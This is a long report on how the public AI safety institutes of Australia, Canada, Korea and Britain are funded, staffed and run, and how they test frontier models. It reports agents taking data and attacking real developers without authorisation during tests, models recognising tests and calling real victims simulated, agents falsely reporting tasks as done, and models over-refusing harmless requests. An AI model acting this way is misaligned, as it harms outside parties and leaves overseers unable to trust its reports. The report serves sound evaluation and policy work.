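# Public research agencies of middle powers and the safety of frontier AI

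## Which countries, agencies and AI systems are meant

A handful of companies in the United States and China train the most capable AI models. Most other countries use those models and are affected when they go wrong, but have little say in how they are built. Several of these countries' governments have set up small public institutes to study and test advanced AI, usually in partnership with an older national science agency. Britain did so first, in 2023, and on the largest scale. Canada and South Korea followed in late 2024, and Australia a year later. How much such an institute can contribute depends on whether it has enough computing power and staff who can run a serious test, whether companies let it examine models before release, and whether anyone has to act on its findings.

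An incident in Australia shows why a country that builds none of these models might still want such a body. On 18 June 2026 an AI agent (a model that takes actions on its own, such as browsing websites and running code) belonging to the American company OpenAI got into a public-facing Australian government portal for Medicare statistics and took information without authorisation. OpenAI told the government in September. The Associated Press reported in *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026) that it remained unclear whether the breach had broken any Australian law. The harm turned out to be small, but it fell in Australia while knowledge of what the agent had done stayed with a foreign company for three months.

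### Middle powers and the frontier

In AI, a middle power is a country with real economic or diplomatic weight that cannot direct the development of the most advanced systems alone. Australian ministers and officials use the term for their own country. *Keep Australians safe*, a chapter of the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' National AI Plan of December 2025, describes Australia as a "responsible middle-power" that can get its values into international norms and standards. This usage would puzzle some diplomats, since it groups Australia with Japan, one of the world's largest economies, and Britain, a nuclear power with a permanent seat on the UN Security Council. The grouping makes sense only because it is based on influence over AI.

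A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and a frontier lab is a company that trains such models. Australian government documents use much the same definition, which the Associated Press paraphrases as the most sophisticated models at the cutting edge of current capability. Under both definitions, a model stops counting as a frontier model when its rivals improve, even though it can still help a fraudster or a hacker as much as it could before. An agency that monitors only frontier models will therefore miss some of the risk.

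Canada has a domestic AI company, Cohere, but no frontier lab. Cohere trains its own large language models and sells them mainly to businesses, but its models have not ranked with the most capable. The Canadian government has signed a memorandum of understanding (a written statement of intended cooperation, usually not legally binding) with the company.

Korea is harder to place, because its government is paying for a national attempt to catch up. The Ministry of Science and ICT runs a contest, the Independent AI Foundation Model project, in which Korean developers share public money for graphics processors and the weakest are eliminated round by round. The aim was a model with 95% of the performance of the world's best. Money Today's *National Representative AI Second Selection* (2026) gives the results of the August 2026 review. The best Korean entry, from the start-up Motif, scored 47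 on a composite index of benchmark scores. Claude Opus, from the American lab Anthropic, scored 63, and the next two American models scored 62 and 61. The newspaper put the 95% target at more than 57 points, although 95% of the top score would be nearly 60.

Motif was then eliminated from the contest anyway. Benchmarks counted for 40 of the 100 marks, expert ratings for 35 and user ratings for 25, and the users' marks separated the four finalists most. The three remaining developers, Upstage, SK Telecom and LG AI Research, had therefore all scored 47 or less on the index. The index is not a proportional scale, so 47 against 63 does not mean three quarters as useful or three quarters as dangerous. Still, the ministry took the gap seriously enough to consider restructuring the project and concentrating its limited stock of processors on a single developer. If that works, Korea may one day have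 a frontier lab, but it did not have one in August 2026. Korea's institute has developers close at hand, which Australia's mostly lacks, but the models most likely to show a dangerous new capability first still come from abroad.

Britain is difficult to classify because it hosts a frontier lab but does not control it. Google DeepMind, which trains frontier models, has its headquarters in London, and British law applies to its offices and staff. But its American parent company, based in California, has the final say on what it builds, how much it spends and when it releases a model. Britain therefore still counts as a middle power on the definition above, though a well-placed one. Australia, Canada and South Korea host no equivalent lab, so what has worked for Britain may not work for them.

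### Evaluators and regulators

A public research agency is a government-funded science body that answers to the government. CSIRO in Australia, the National Research Council in Canada and the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute (ETRI) in Korea are examples, and AI safety is a small part of each agency's work. An AI safety institute is a government body set up specifically to study and test advanced AI. Korea's institute is part of ETRI, while those in Australia and Canada are part of ministries and work with the research agencies. This difference affects who employs the scientists and who sets their priorities.

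An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, what it tends to do, or how well its safeguards hold. An evaluator is a body that runs such tests and reports the results. A regulator, unlike an evaluator, can require a company to hand over information or change a product, and can penalise it for refusing. One organisation could in principle do both jobs, but the institutes in Australia, Canada and Korea describe themselves as evaluators.

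The Australian government took a few months to say consistently that its AI Safety Institute is not a regulator. The ministers' announcement of 25 November 2025, *Establishment of Australian AI Safety Institute* (Ayres and Charlton, 2025), promised that the institute would have the "capability to ensure AI companies are compliant with Australian law", which is a regulator's work. A week later, the National AI Plan gave the institute only the role of supporting existing regulators in that work. In February 2026, officials told their minister plainly that the institute "is not a compliance or enforcement body" and has no statutory powers (powers granted by an Act of Parliament). The statement appears in internal briefings that the Department of Industry, Science and Resources released under freedom of information law as *Establishing the Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2026). These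 briefings deserve more weight than the press release because the officials were describing an institute they had to build. In July, Andrew Charlton said in his speech *AI Safety Forum* that the institute works closely with regulators "without being a regulator itself".

Under this arrangement, regulators, not the institute, have the power to act on a finding. For example, if the institute discovers that a model gives dangerous medical advice, it can tell the medical device regulator, which may not have a law that applies. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources also expects regulators to report gaps in the law to the institute. The argument for this design is that regulators already know their sectors and can apply existing law quickly. Its weakness is that some risks, such as a general-purpose model evading human control, don't belong to any sector. After the Medicare breach,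 the government announced plans for a separate AI safety regulator.

### Three ways to build an institute

The Australian institute is a branch of the industry department's Technology and Digital Policy Division. According to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources, the institute has four teams. Technical AI Safety Evaluation does hands-on testing and related research. Emerging AI Risks tracks new developments and reported harms. AI Risk Advisory advises agencies and regulators, and handles relations with outside experts and the intelligence community. AI Regulatory Engagement sorts requests from the public sector and checks what the responsible regulators have done about a given risk. Three of the four teams therefore gather information or move it around government, although the plan for setting up the institute put technical experts first in recruiting. The institute passes its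 insights to the National AI Centre, which turns them into guidance for businesses. The institute itself does not advise the public directly.

In *About us*, Australia's AI Safety Institute names two partners for technical help: the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's signals intelligence and cybersecurity agency, and CSIRO, the national science agency. CSIRO, which has the greater research depth, leads a project on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. Charlton describes the institute as supporting that project. The institute has also turned to the Gradient Institute, a research organisation outside government, for work on what happens when many AI agents interact.

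The department expected the institute to be operating from April 2026 and ready to test frontier models in-house by the end of that month. Kate Conroy, who had led AI work for the Royal Australian Air Force, became its head that spring. Charlton said in July that the team included people who had worked at the British institute and at Google DeepMind. Such experience is scarce and valuable to a small institute, but hiring people who have it can create conflicts of interest. The department's answer was that recruits become public servants and must follow the ordinary rules on conflicts and security.

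Canada chose a smaller centre and gave more of the work to outside organisations. *Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2025), a briefing note that Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada prepared for parliamentary questions, describes a dedicated office in the department that leads on policy and international engagement, and two streams of research. The first is managed by CIFAR, the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research, a Toronto charity that funds researchers. Under the agreement, CIFAR pays Canadian and foreign experts to pursue questions they have largely framed themselves. By late 2025 it had announced ten short, high-risk projects and two longer collaborations, one on fake content reaching the courts and the other on AI models that handle dialects badly.

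The National Research Council runs the second stream under a memorandum of understanding with the department, and the government picks the topics. By the time of the note, the council had started 13 projects on topics such as deepfake detection, the risks of autonomous agents, and benchmarks for AI models. The Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute also counts joint testing with other countries' institutes among its government-directed work. Of the two streams, this is the one a minister could turn to for an answer about a particular model. A researcher with a CIFAR grant may produce better science, but the results may come two years after the model has gone out of use.

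The Canadian mandate ranges from impersonation and fraud using synthetic content (AI-generated text, images, audio or video) to systems that may be dangerous or hinder human oversight. The Korea AI Safety Institute describes a narrower task in *AI Safety Assessment*. It says it concentrates on risks that need managing at the national level, such as models that could help someone make chemical or biological weapons and models that could escape human oversight by deceiving people or copying themselves without permission. Its listed tasks are to classify such risks, develop assessment frameworks with industry and universities, run evaluations, and build the datasets and tools for them.

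The Korean institute opened in November 2024 inside ETRI, a large government laboratory, rather than inside a ministry. It also has a statutory basis in Korea's AI Basic Act. The Australian institute is a branch of a government department, and a later government could merge or rename it without asking parliament to amend an Act. The Korean law may make its institute harder to abolish, but that doesn't necessarily mean it gives the institute more powers.

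All of these institutes belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members test models together.

### Money and people

Published figures for the Australian budget differ slightly. The authoritative figure is A$29.8 million over four years from the 2025–26 financial year, then A$7.9 million a year from 2029–30. It comes from the Australian Government's *Policy decisions taken since the 2025 PEFO*, part of the mid-year budget update. The yearly amounts in the same table (A$3.6 million, A$10.5 million, A$7.8 million and A$8.0 million) add up to A$29.9 million because of rounding. This is probably why *AI on a budget*, Jennifer Dudley-Nicholson's news report on a Senate hearing in June 2026, gives A$29.9 million. *Australia's government has woken up to the risks of AI* (Kimberlee Weatherall, 2026) gives A$29.4 million, which matches neither.

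Canada committed C$50 million over five years. Of that, C$27 million goes to the charity CIFAR between November 2024 and March 2029, according to the public record of the agreement from Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada. For Britain, Dudley-Nicholson reports about A$120 million a year, and Weatherall about A$460 million from the 2025 spending review. The two figures are consistent if the larger one covers a little under four years. Neither source's comparison includes Korea. The British founding date below is from *AI Security Institute* (2026), an entry in the OECD's database of AI policies.

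| Institute | Start | Organisation and staff | Public funding | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australian institute | Announced November 2025; operations planned from April 2026 | Branch of the industry department with four teams; still recruiting in June 2026 | A$29.8 million over four years, then A$7.9 million a year | About A$7.5 million |
| Canadian institute | November 2024 | Office in the industry department; research through the National Research Council and CIFAR | C$50 million over five years, of which C$27 million for CIFAR | C$10 million |
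| Korean institute | November 2024 | Part of ETRI | No figure in these comparisons | No figure in these comparisons |
| UK AI Security Institute (AI Safety Institute until February 2025) | November 2023 | Government institute that grew out of a taskforce of April 2023 | About A$460 million in the 2025 spending review | About A$120 million |

The British institute has roughly sixteen times the annual budget of the Australian one. At the June hearing, the independent senator David Pocock pressed the industry minister, Tim Ayres, on this gap. Ayres answered that the investment was substantial, that the capability would grow, and that the government had deliberately followed Britain and Canada in putting the institute inside a department. The last point is fair about structure but doesn't address the funding gap. Singapore also spends more than Australia, despite having less than a quarter of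 its population. Weatherall puts the budget of Singapore's institute at around A$11 million a year.

More than half of the Canadian money goes to outside researchers through CIFAR. The remaining C$23 million over five years, or C$4.6 million a year, covers the central office, the government-directed projects and anything else. So the Canadian institute, which the senator cited as better funded, may well have less to spend on government-directed testing than the Australian one. The Australian figure also understates the institute's resources, because it leaves out what the partners contribute. In the same budget update, the Australian Government gave CSIRO an extra A$233.0 million over two years to maintain its research and plan the consolidation of its property. Only a small part of that could relate to AI safety, but the institute can call on the staff and laboratories it supports.

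Budgets also give a rough idea of head counts. If a technical specialist costs a department A$200,000 a year with overheads, the Australian institute's eventual budget of A$7.9 million a year would pay for about 40 people, with nothing left for computers, travel or contracts with outside researchers. The British budget would pay for 600. The A$200,000 is an assumed round number, and probably low for people whom AI companies would like to hire. Weatherall notes that OpenAI alone spent US$19 billion on research and development in 2025.

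## What it takes to test a frontier model

Evaluation capacity means the people, methods, equipment and security that an agency needs to run evaluations itself. An agency without it can still be well informed, because the UK AI Security Institute publishes many of its findings, AI companies publish their own, and institutes share results with one another. But an agency that only receives results can't choose the question being tested, rerun the test when the company updates the model, search the records for a mistake, or find out whether a safeguard that works in English also works in Korean. And when the results come from the company that built the model, the tester has a stake in the outcome.

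### From a risk to a report

An evaluation starts with a risk and someone who needs to know about it. In July 2026 the Network completed its first guidance for outside testers, and several members published advice alongside it. In the UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the French institute advises testers who are short of money to settle first who will use the result and which findings would change what they do next, then run a light test, and go deeper only if the light test finds something. Suppose a government worries that criminals with little skill could use a new model to break into companies. "Cyber risk" is too vague to test, but a tester can find out whether the model, working alone, can get from a first foothold in a mid-sized company's network to a protected file.

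The tester then turns the question into tasks. For hacking, the British institute uses two kinds. In a capture-the-flag challenge, the model has to retrieve a hidden piece of data, called the flag. The institute has used 95 of these challenges since 2023, according to ProPakistani's *GPT 5.5 Reportedly Ahead of Anthropic's Hyped Up Mythos in Cybersecurity Test* (2026). A cyber range is a more ambitious test in which experts build a simulated network of computers and services, and the attacker must complete a long chain of steps. One British range, called The Last Ones, has 32 steps. Ranges come closer to answering the government's question, though the British institute notes that they have lacked the active defenders and defensive tools of a well-protected company.

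The next step is elicitation, which means getting the model to perform as well as it can. Testers give it software tools, a budget of tokens (the short chunks of text that a model reads and writes) and several attempts. They usually also switch off its safeguards so that refusals don't hide what it can do. A poor set-up can make a dangerous model look harmless, and testers cannot detect the mistake from the score alone. The British institute has said that its cyber tests may slightly underestimate open-weight models because it had not tuned the tests for them, according to The Decoder's *open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*.

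A small agency does not have to write its own testing software. The British institute gives away its framework, Inspect, and several other national institutes already use it, according to *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026).

A score also needs a human baseline, meaning how well or how fast people do the same task. The British institute estimates that a cybersecurity expert would need about 20 hours for The Last Ones, according to Money Today's *Can't verify safety before launch?*. Measuring the baseline would cost much more than estimating it, because an agency would have to hire specialists and watch them work. Five people for 20 hours each, at an assumed US$150 an hour, would cost US$15,000. A run of the same kind of test with one of Anthropic's Opus models cost about US$85, so measuring the baseline would cost as much as about 175 runs.

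Grading is easy when the task has a flag, since a computer can check whether the model found it. Free-text output, such as advice on making a poison, is much harder to grade and requires experts with a marking scheme or a second model acting as judge. The Canadian institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?* warns that a judging model can systematically misclassify refusals and skew the overall score. People can correct for this by checking a sample of the grades. Somebody also has to read the logs, because a model may fail when a tool crashes or succeed because of a fault in the test.

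In the report, the Canadian institute wants evaluators to state the purpose, the method, the exact version and settings of the model, the uncertainty, and any ties to the developer. It also wants them to withhold data on weapons, working methods for bypassing safeguards, and a large share of the test questions. Published questions end up in the training data of later models, which can then score well from memory. Withholding the questions protects the test, but an agency that isn't among the trusted recipients can't repeat it.

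### How much ten attempts can establish

In the spring of 2026 the British institute set an OpenAI model to work on The Last Ones ten times, and the model completed the attack twice. A summary by gentic.news identifies it as GPT-5.5. (Yellow's *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* gives GPT-5.5 three successes. With so few runs, the discrepancy hardly matters.)

Two in ten is 20%. The true success rate, the one a very long series of attempts would settle on, could be a good deal higher or lower. Statisticians express this doubt as a 95% confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that captures the true rate in about 95 of every 100 such experiments. The simplest textbook formula would give −5% to 45% here, and a negative success rate is impossible. The Wilson method avoids that. It collects all the true rates under which the observed result would be unsurprising.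 With *n* runs, an observed share *p* and *z* = 1.96, the two limits are:

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*)

For two successes in ten, this comes to (0.392 ± 0.314) ÷ 1.384, or about 6% to 51%, so the model might succeed anywhere from once in seventeen tries to once in two. The table gives the interval for several other results.

| Successes | Observed rate | 95% interval |
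|---|---|---|
| 0 of 10 | 0% | 0% to 28% |
| 2 of 10 | 20% | 6% to 51% |
| 3 of 10 | 30% | 11% to 60% |
| 6 of 10 | 60% | 31% to 83% |
| 12 of 12 | 100% | 76% to 100% |
| 20 of 100 | 20% | 13% to 29% |

Ten times as many runs make the interval about a third as wide. Whether that is worth paying for depends on the question. If a minister asks whether a model can do something dangerous at all, one clean success is enough, and ten runs may well do. Ten failures are much less informative. If a model succeeds 5% of the time, all ten runs would fail about 60% of the time, yet a criminal who made 50 attempts would have a 92% chance of succeeding at least once. A small agency that can afford only ten runs therefore shouldn't declare a model safe because all ten failed.

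Comparing models takes even more runs. Yellow reports that a newer version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts, against three of ten for the earlier version. If the two versions were equally able, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 37% of the time. The newer version also completed a second range, modelled on an industrial control system, that no model had completed before, which is better evidence of progress. The Canadian institute makes the same point about comparisons with the example of a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly. The interval around that score runs from 74% to 89%, so a rival that scores 87 may be no better.

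These intervals have a limit that more runs on the same network cannot fix. A tester learns a lot about one simulated network from a hundred attempts at it, but rather little about others. Ten attempts at each of ten networks would usually be more informative for the same fee to the AI company, but the networks themselves are the main expense.

### Cheap to run, expensive to build and staff

The British institute's latest result shows the difference in cost clearly. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports tests on the hardest range the institute has built. Unlike the earlier ranges, Zero Energy has no deliberately planted way in, and its security controls are stronger. GPT-6.2 Astra, an OpenAI model, compromised the network in all 12 of its runs without human help, and its predecessor GPT-6 Astra did so in all 11 runs that finished. The older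 GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, a difference large enough to establish with no more than a dozen runs.

*GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the median successful run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Twelve runs at GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost would total about $2,000, which any of the institutes could afford.

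The model achieved its 12 out of 12 under favourable conditions. The institute had switched off its cyber safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and, as Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes, an error in the set-up gave the model a head start. A member of the public using the released model against a defended company would face a harder task. The result still suggests progress, because in April the best models had only just begun to complete The Last Ones, an imitation of a small and weakly defended company.

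Zero Energy took five months to design, build and secure. Constantin reports that the institute worked with a security firm, SpecterOps, and that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. If five specialists had spent those months on it, at the assumed A$200,000 a year each, their time alone would have cost about A$417,000. That is more than a hundred times the price of the 12 runs, and about an eighteenth of the Australian institute's average annual budget. The range was little help in ranking the strongest models after its first use, because both Astra models had beaten it every time. Henry de Zoete, the institute's chief executive, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer." An agency that wants to continue measuring frontier models therefore has to keep building new ranges.

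A small agency could instead rent a cyber range, which is probably the sensible way to start cyber testing. SpecterOps advertises dozens of ready-made scenarios in *Cyber Ranges for AI*, along with custom ones and a hosting service. The agency will still need people who can tell whether a rented network resembles the ones it worries about, and who can work out why a model failed.

People who can test frontier models are scarce. When the Department of Industry, Science and Resources advertised for a senior AI safety engineer at the Australian institute, it expected about five years of direct work on training, tuning, evaluating or operating advanced models, and about three years for the junior post. Few people in Australia are likely to have five years of that experience, because the companies that train frontier models are elsewhere. The senior post was on a public-service pay scale, and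 the successful candidate would build the testing tools, run large-scale tests, diagnose failures and write up the results.

Britain has shown that a government can hire such people anyway. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit its institute with bringing top technical talent into government on lower salaries than private firms offer. They don't say how much lower, and some of the attraction was surely the chance to examine unreleased models with equally skilled colleagues, which a new institute of a few dozen people can't promise. The British institute also looked for staff abroad. *AI Safety Institutes*, an essay published on the OECD's AI policy site in about 2024, reports that it opened an office in San Francisco after hiring leading researchers from large AI companies. The essay suggests secondments and shared tools for countries without the money and expertise to evaluate the latest systems,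 as some probably are. A six-month secondment to London might teach an Australian or Korean engineer more than a year of working alone, but the engineer's home country would benefit only if the engineer returned.

### Keeping the model inside the test

An agency that tests for dangerous abilities must be able to contain them. The UK AI Security Institute gave AI agents a security challenge with some safety filters disabled and with access to the open internet, reasoning that a real attacker would have such access. On 28 July 2026, its security team noticed unusual data leaving the research systems. The institute's *Incident Report* states that in 10 of the 122 runs of this challenge, an agent had acted against real people and organisations that had nothing to do with the test.

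Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 accounted for nine of those cases, in 43 runs, according to the company's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst one, it tried to get malicious code accepted into a real software project. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that the developer in charge refused the code and that the institute found no resulting harm.

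The institute contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it, but it discovered it only after the agents had acted, and only because a security team was watching the network. Cleaning up took much longer. The institute paused its riskiest cyber evaluations and searched around 40,000 old test transcripts for similar behaviour. It did not announce until the start of October, in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), that it could resume most of its work. By then several of its teams, with help from the National Cyber Security Centre, had tightened control of internet access, introduced live monitoring and reassessed the design of their tests. An institute with one technical team would have had to stop nearly everything else for those two months.

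The problem remains when an agency hires a contractor. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which its models gained unauthorised access to outside systems during tests built by a single partner. The models had been told that they were in a simulation with no internet connection, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet. The partner's mistake was ordinary, and a small agency renting a cyber range could easily make it too.

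By November the Australian government had drawn up its own advice, *Securing AI testing environments*, published on the Australian Signals Directorate's cybersecurity site. It advises organisations to work out beforehand how an agent could misuse its tools, to give it few permissions and short-lived passwords, and to rehearse an emergency shutdown. It also cautions against relying on instructions to the model or on the model's own safeguards. After its incident, the British institute similarly concluded in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) that the test environment has to prevent harm however the model behaves. The Australian institute already has the Signals Directorate as a partner, so it may be better equipped for containment than its size suggests.

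### Models that recognise a test

The July incident exposed a second difficulty, which better containment would not have solved. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes follow-up experiments that placed the model in simulated copies of the original challenge. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. Models from other companies gave similar results, though the pattern was strongest in Mythos 5.

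A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in ordinary use, and the agency will then miss a fault it should have caught. Or the model may behave worse because it believes nothing is at stake, and the developer can dismiss the result as an artefact of the simulation. Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to reject that excuse and to count bad behaviour as important evidence of a fault, even when the model's reasoning describes the victims as simulated. This seems right, because the July victims were real and the model's reasoning about them was much the same.

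Good behaviour is harder to interpret. Newer models did better in this scenario, but Anthropic and the British institute disagree about whether training had improved them or they had become better at detecting evaluations, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Both organisations have excellent access and many specialists, so a smaller agency with less access should expect to be unsure more often.

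A model may behave differently when it suspects it is being tested, which most affects tests of what it tends to do. If a model breaks into a simulated network, it has the ability to do so, whether or not it believed the network was real. A failure is less conclusive, because a model that suspects a test might hold back. An agency new to this work would therefore do well to start by testing abilities, and to test tendencies once it can build realistic test environments and read the model's reasoning at length.

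### Whether a small agency should specialise

The Australian institute has a sixteenth of the British institute's budget, so it could try to cover the same ground thinly or focus on part of it. The case for focusing rests on several claims, some stronger than others.

Each field of risk mostly needs its own experts. Someone who can build a realistic company network usually can't judge whether a model's advice on a pathogen would work. The testing software, the statistics and much of the containment can be reused across fields, but each field needs its own tasks, baselines and marking schemes, which probably take up most of the money, judging by the Zero Energy figures.

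The argument's next premise is that a small agency cannot maintain expertise in many fields at once. That is hard to dispute for a body of perhaps 40 people. Cavanaugh and Camilleri urge even the much larger British institute to avoid overstretching its technical staff and to work where it can add something unique.

An independent repeat of a British test, even a small one, might catch a set-up error like the one in Zero Energy, so the further premise that a small copy would add little needs care. But a small agency can't usefully join the race to build ever harder ranges, because it would always come second and its results would arrive after newer models had replaced the ones it tested.

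Another argument is that some tests will go undone unless a particular country does them. The Canadian institute notes that the language and style of a prompt can determine the result of an evaluation. A British team has no special reason to test whether safeguards hold in Korean or Quebec French, and few of its staff could grade the answers. Similarly, a cyber range modelled on Australia's electricity grid needs engineers who know that grid, and a government would probably not want to send the plans abroad. In such areas, a small agency can be the best in the world with fairly modest means. It could also specialise in a single risk, such as fraud with cloned voices, but that work isn't tied to one country, so a richer institute could take it over.

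All this leads to a division of labour by region or theme, which *AI Safety Institutes* suggested early on. The weakest part of the argument is that it depends on agencies sharing what they find. An agency that specialises in language needs others to warn it about biological weapons. In *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, Thurnherr (2025) argues that the British and American institutes have an interest in sharing some categories of information with the Network, but should deliberately withhold others and decide on the rest case by case. The most alarming findings are likely to be the most sensitive. The institutes that supply information can also lose their own access to models. In the autumn of 2026, the British institute went 17 days without its usual early access to new American models after the White House asked companies to hold them back.

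The objection doesn't make copying the British institute any more affordable, but it does mean that a specialist institute should keep a few generalists who can rerun a borrowed test in Inspect, read the logs and notice when a foreign summary leaves out something important. A good speciality may also give other institutes a reason to share, since a test that only Korea can run is useful to Britain.

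The Australian institute's job advertisement suggests a broader approach instead. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources wanted its first recruits to assess chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse, cyberattacks, loss of control, manipulation of information, and wider risks to society. It is reasonable to monitor all of these, but building tests for them all would leave about eight people for each field once the institute is fully funded, even if it spent nothing on computing.

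## What the agencies have tested and published

An agency's published work is better evidence of its capacity than its budget or job advertisements, but it is incomplete because some findings are too dangerous to release. The Canadian institute allows for this in its guidance for evaluators, published in July 2026 through its ministry, Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (ISED). Under this guidance, the public should get enough information to interpret a result, trusted bodies such as other governments' institutes can have more sensitive detail, and the developer may need a full account of any weakness to fix it. A short public report can therefore come from a thorough test. But if an agency publishes neither a number nor a method, outsiders can't tell whether the test was thorough.

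### Korea

The Korean institute has tested dozens of models but has not published most of the results. In May 2026 it published a list of 42 Korean and foreign models that it had evaluated between January 2025 and April 2026. Lee Na-yeon (2026) reports in *'깜깜이' 평가 벗는다…AI안전연구소, 모델 성적표 공개 기조로*, an article for the technology site ZDNet Korea, that the list named the models and the subjects of the tests but included no data. A company on the list can therefore advertise that the national institute has tested its model, even though customers cannot tell from the list how the model performed.

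On 29 December 2025, South Korea's Ministry of Science and ICT announced the results of the country's first AI safety evaluation. It tested Kanana Essence 1.5, a model from Kakao, the company behind Korea's most popular messaging app. According to Edaily, the ministry ran the evaluation with Korea's AI Safety Institute and the Telecommunications Technology Association, a Korean standards and testing body. MLex's *South Korea conducts first AI-model safety evaluation in bid to develop expertise* (2025) reports that Kanana scored higher on various safety benchmarks than Llama 3.1, from the US company Meta, and Mistral 0.3, from France's Mistral AI. The evaluators used Korea's own tools.

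The result is limited in scope because none of the three models was a frontier model. Kanana Essence 1.5 has 9.8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training), and Kakao has a larger version with 32.5 billion. The foreign models were of similar size, so the comparison was fair in that respect. But Meta and Mistral AI had released them in the middle of 2024, and a Korean business choosing a model in December 2025 would have had newer ones to consider.

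A model can also get a high safety score by refusing harmless requests along with harmful ones, for example by refusing every question about medicines, even a nurse's. To interpret Kanana's lead, we would need to know how often each model refused harmless requests and whether the questions were in Korean. If they were, Kanana probably had an advantage, though one that matters to Korean users.

Anyone can download the two foreign models, so outsiders could check at least half of the comparison if they had some of the questions and the marking rules, but MLex describes the evaluation tools as proprietary. The ministry that announced the Korean model's good marks also has a conflict of interest, because it is paying for Korea's national effort to catch up in AI. The result may still be right, but these problems make an independent repeat more valuable.

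In August 2026 the ministry told Money Today that published government evaluations of commercial models were very rare. It counted two from Britain, both produced jointly with the United States, and none from Canada, Australia, Japan or Singapore. The count for Britain was wrong, since the same article describes the British institute's published test of an OpenAI model on The Last Ones.

By then the Korean institute had promised to be more open. On 15 June it published detailed results from a joint test with Singapore of whether AI agents leak sensitive data. Lee calls this effectively the institute's first report with detailed figures. The agents sometimes looked up or passed on sensitive information while carrying out ordinary instructions, and agents that did the task well didn't always handle data safely. Some reported a job as finished without having run the tool it required. The institutes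 replaced the models' names with letters, so a bank that uses the report to learn what to watch for in an AI agent can't tell which products to avoid.

The institute's director, Kim Myung-joo, said that it would publish as much as possible of its future evaluations unless the company concerned refused, and that it might hide some names on request. This is an improvement on a bare list, but the companies with the worst results have the most reason to refuse. Suppose the institute tests 20 models and finds serious problems in five. If the companies behind four of those five refuse and the others agree, the public will see 16 results, only one of them bad, and conclude that about 6% of models have serious problems when the true share is 25%. The institute could reduce this distortion by announcing how many companies refused.

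Lee also reports that people in the industry suspect the institute had kept quiet partly to avoid exposing the gap between Korean models and those of the large American companies. If so, the new policy will be hardest to follow when a model from the government's own development contest does badly.

The Korea Internet & Security Agency (KISA) deals with online security and, like the institute, comes under the science ministry. Digital Today reported on 12 June 2026 that KISA had just begun a trial of GPT-5.5 Cyber, an OpenAI model with looser safeguards for security specialists, and there were no findings yet. KISA wanted to know whether the model could help defenders find and respond to threats in practice. If it could, KISA planned to use it to check software, including open-source programs, and to inspect important infrastructure. Because the trial tests usefulness, a good result would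 not show that the model is safe for general release.

In an earlier exercise, KISA carried out a simulated attack with one Korean company's cooperation, using Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, and found seven vulnerabilities. The ministry then called an urgent meeting of security chiefs at major companies and issued guidelines for chief executives. Few safety evaluations lead to action so quickly. It is hard to know how much the AI contributed, since a competent human tester might have found the same flaws, and some of them may have been trivial. Outsiders can't check, and the company would be unwise to let them until it has repaired the flaws. KISA could still publish how serious the flaws were, how long the work took, and how a human team did on the same systems.

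Some of the Korean work that is easiest to check comes from another part of ETRI, the laboratory to which the institute belongs. Its researchers released Safe LLaVA, a model that handles both images and text, and HoliSafe, a safety benchmark. ETRI put both on Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models and data, so outside researchers can run the tests themselves. Independent testing is needed because ETRI built both the model and the benchmark.

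The institute has also tried to explain AI risks to Koreans. Korea AISI's *2025년 국제 인공지능 안전 보고서 한국어 버전 공개* (2026) announced an official Korean edition of the International AI Safety Report, an expert assessment of the risks of general-purpose AI. The edition adds examples from Korean law and technology, which a foreign institute was unlikely to provide, though a translation is a modest achievement for a research body. In November, the institute's director told Kim Dong-won (2026), in *김명주 AI안전연구소장 "AI 위험은 이제 시작, 쓰지 않은 사람도 피해자 된다"*, that a country becoming an AI society must give people somewhere to take their new worries.

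### Canada

Canada has published less about particular models and spent more of its money on research by others. The briefing note from Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada gives the subjects of the 13 government-directed projects at the National Research Council, such as safe robotic automation, but no findings. That is natural for young projects, but it means their number measures activity and is not yet much of a guide to results.

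More is public about CIFAR's grants. Davidson (2026) reports in *A Year of Impact for AI Safety in Canada* that CIFAR put C$2.4 million into 12 projects in 2025, involving more than 55 experts. That averages C$200,000 a project, or about C$44,000 an expert, so most of these people must have other salaries, and the grant pays for part of their time or for an assistant. CIFAR's C$27 million averages about C$6 million a year, so it started well below that rate. In March 2026 it announced more than C$1 million in further awards.

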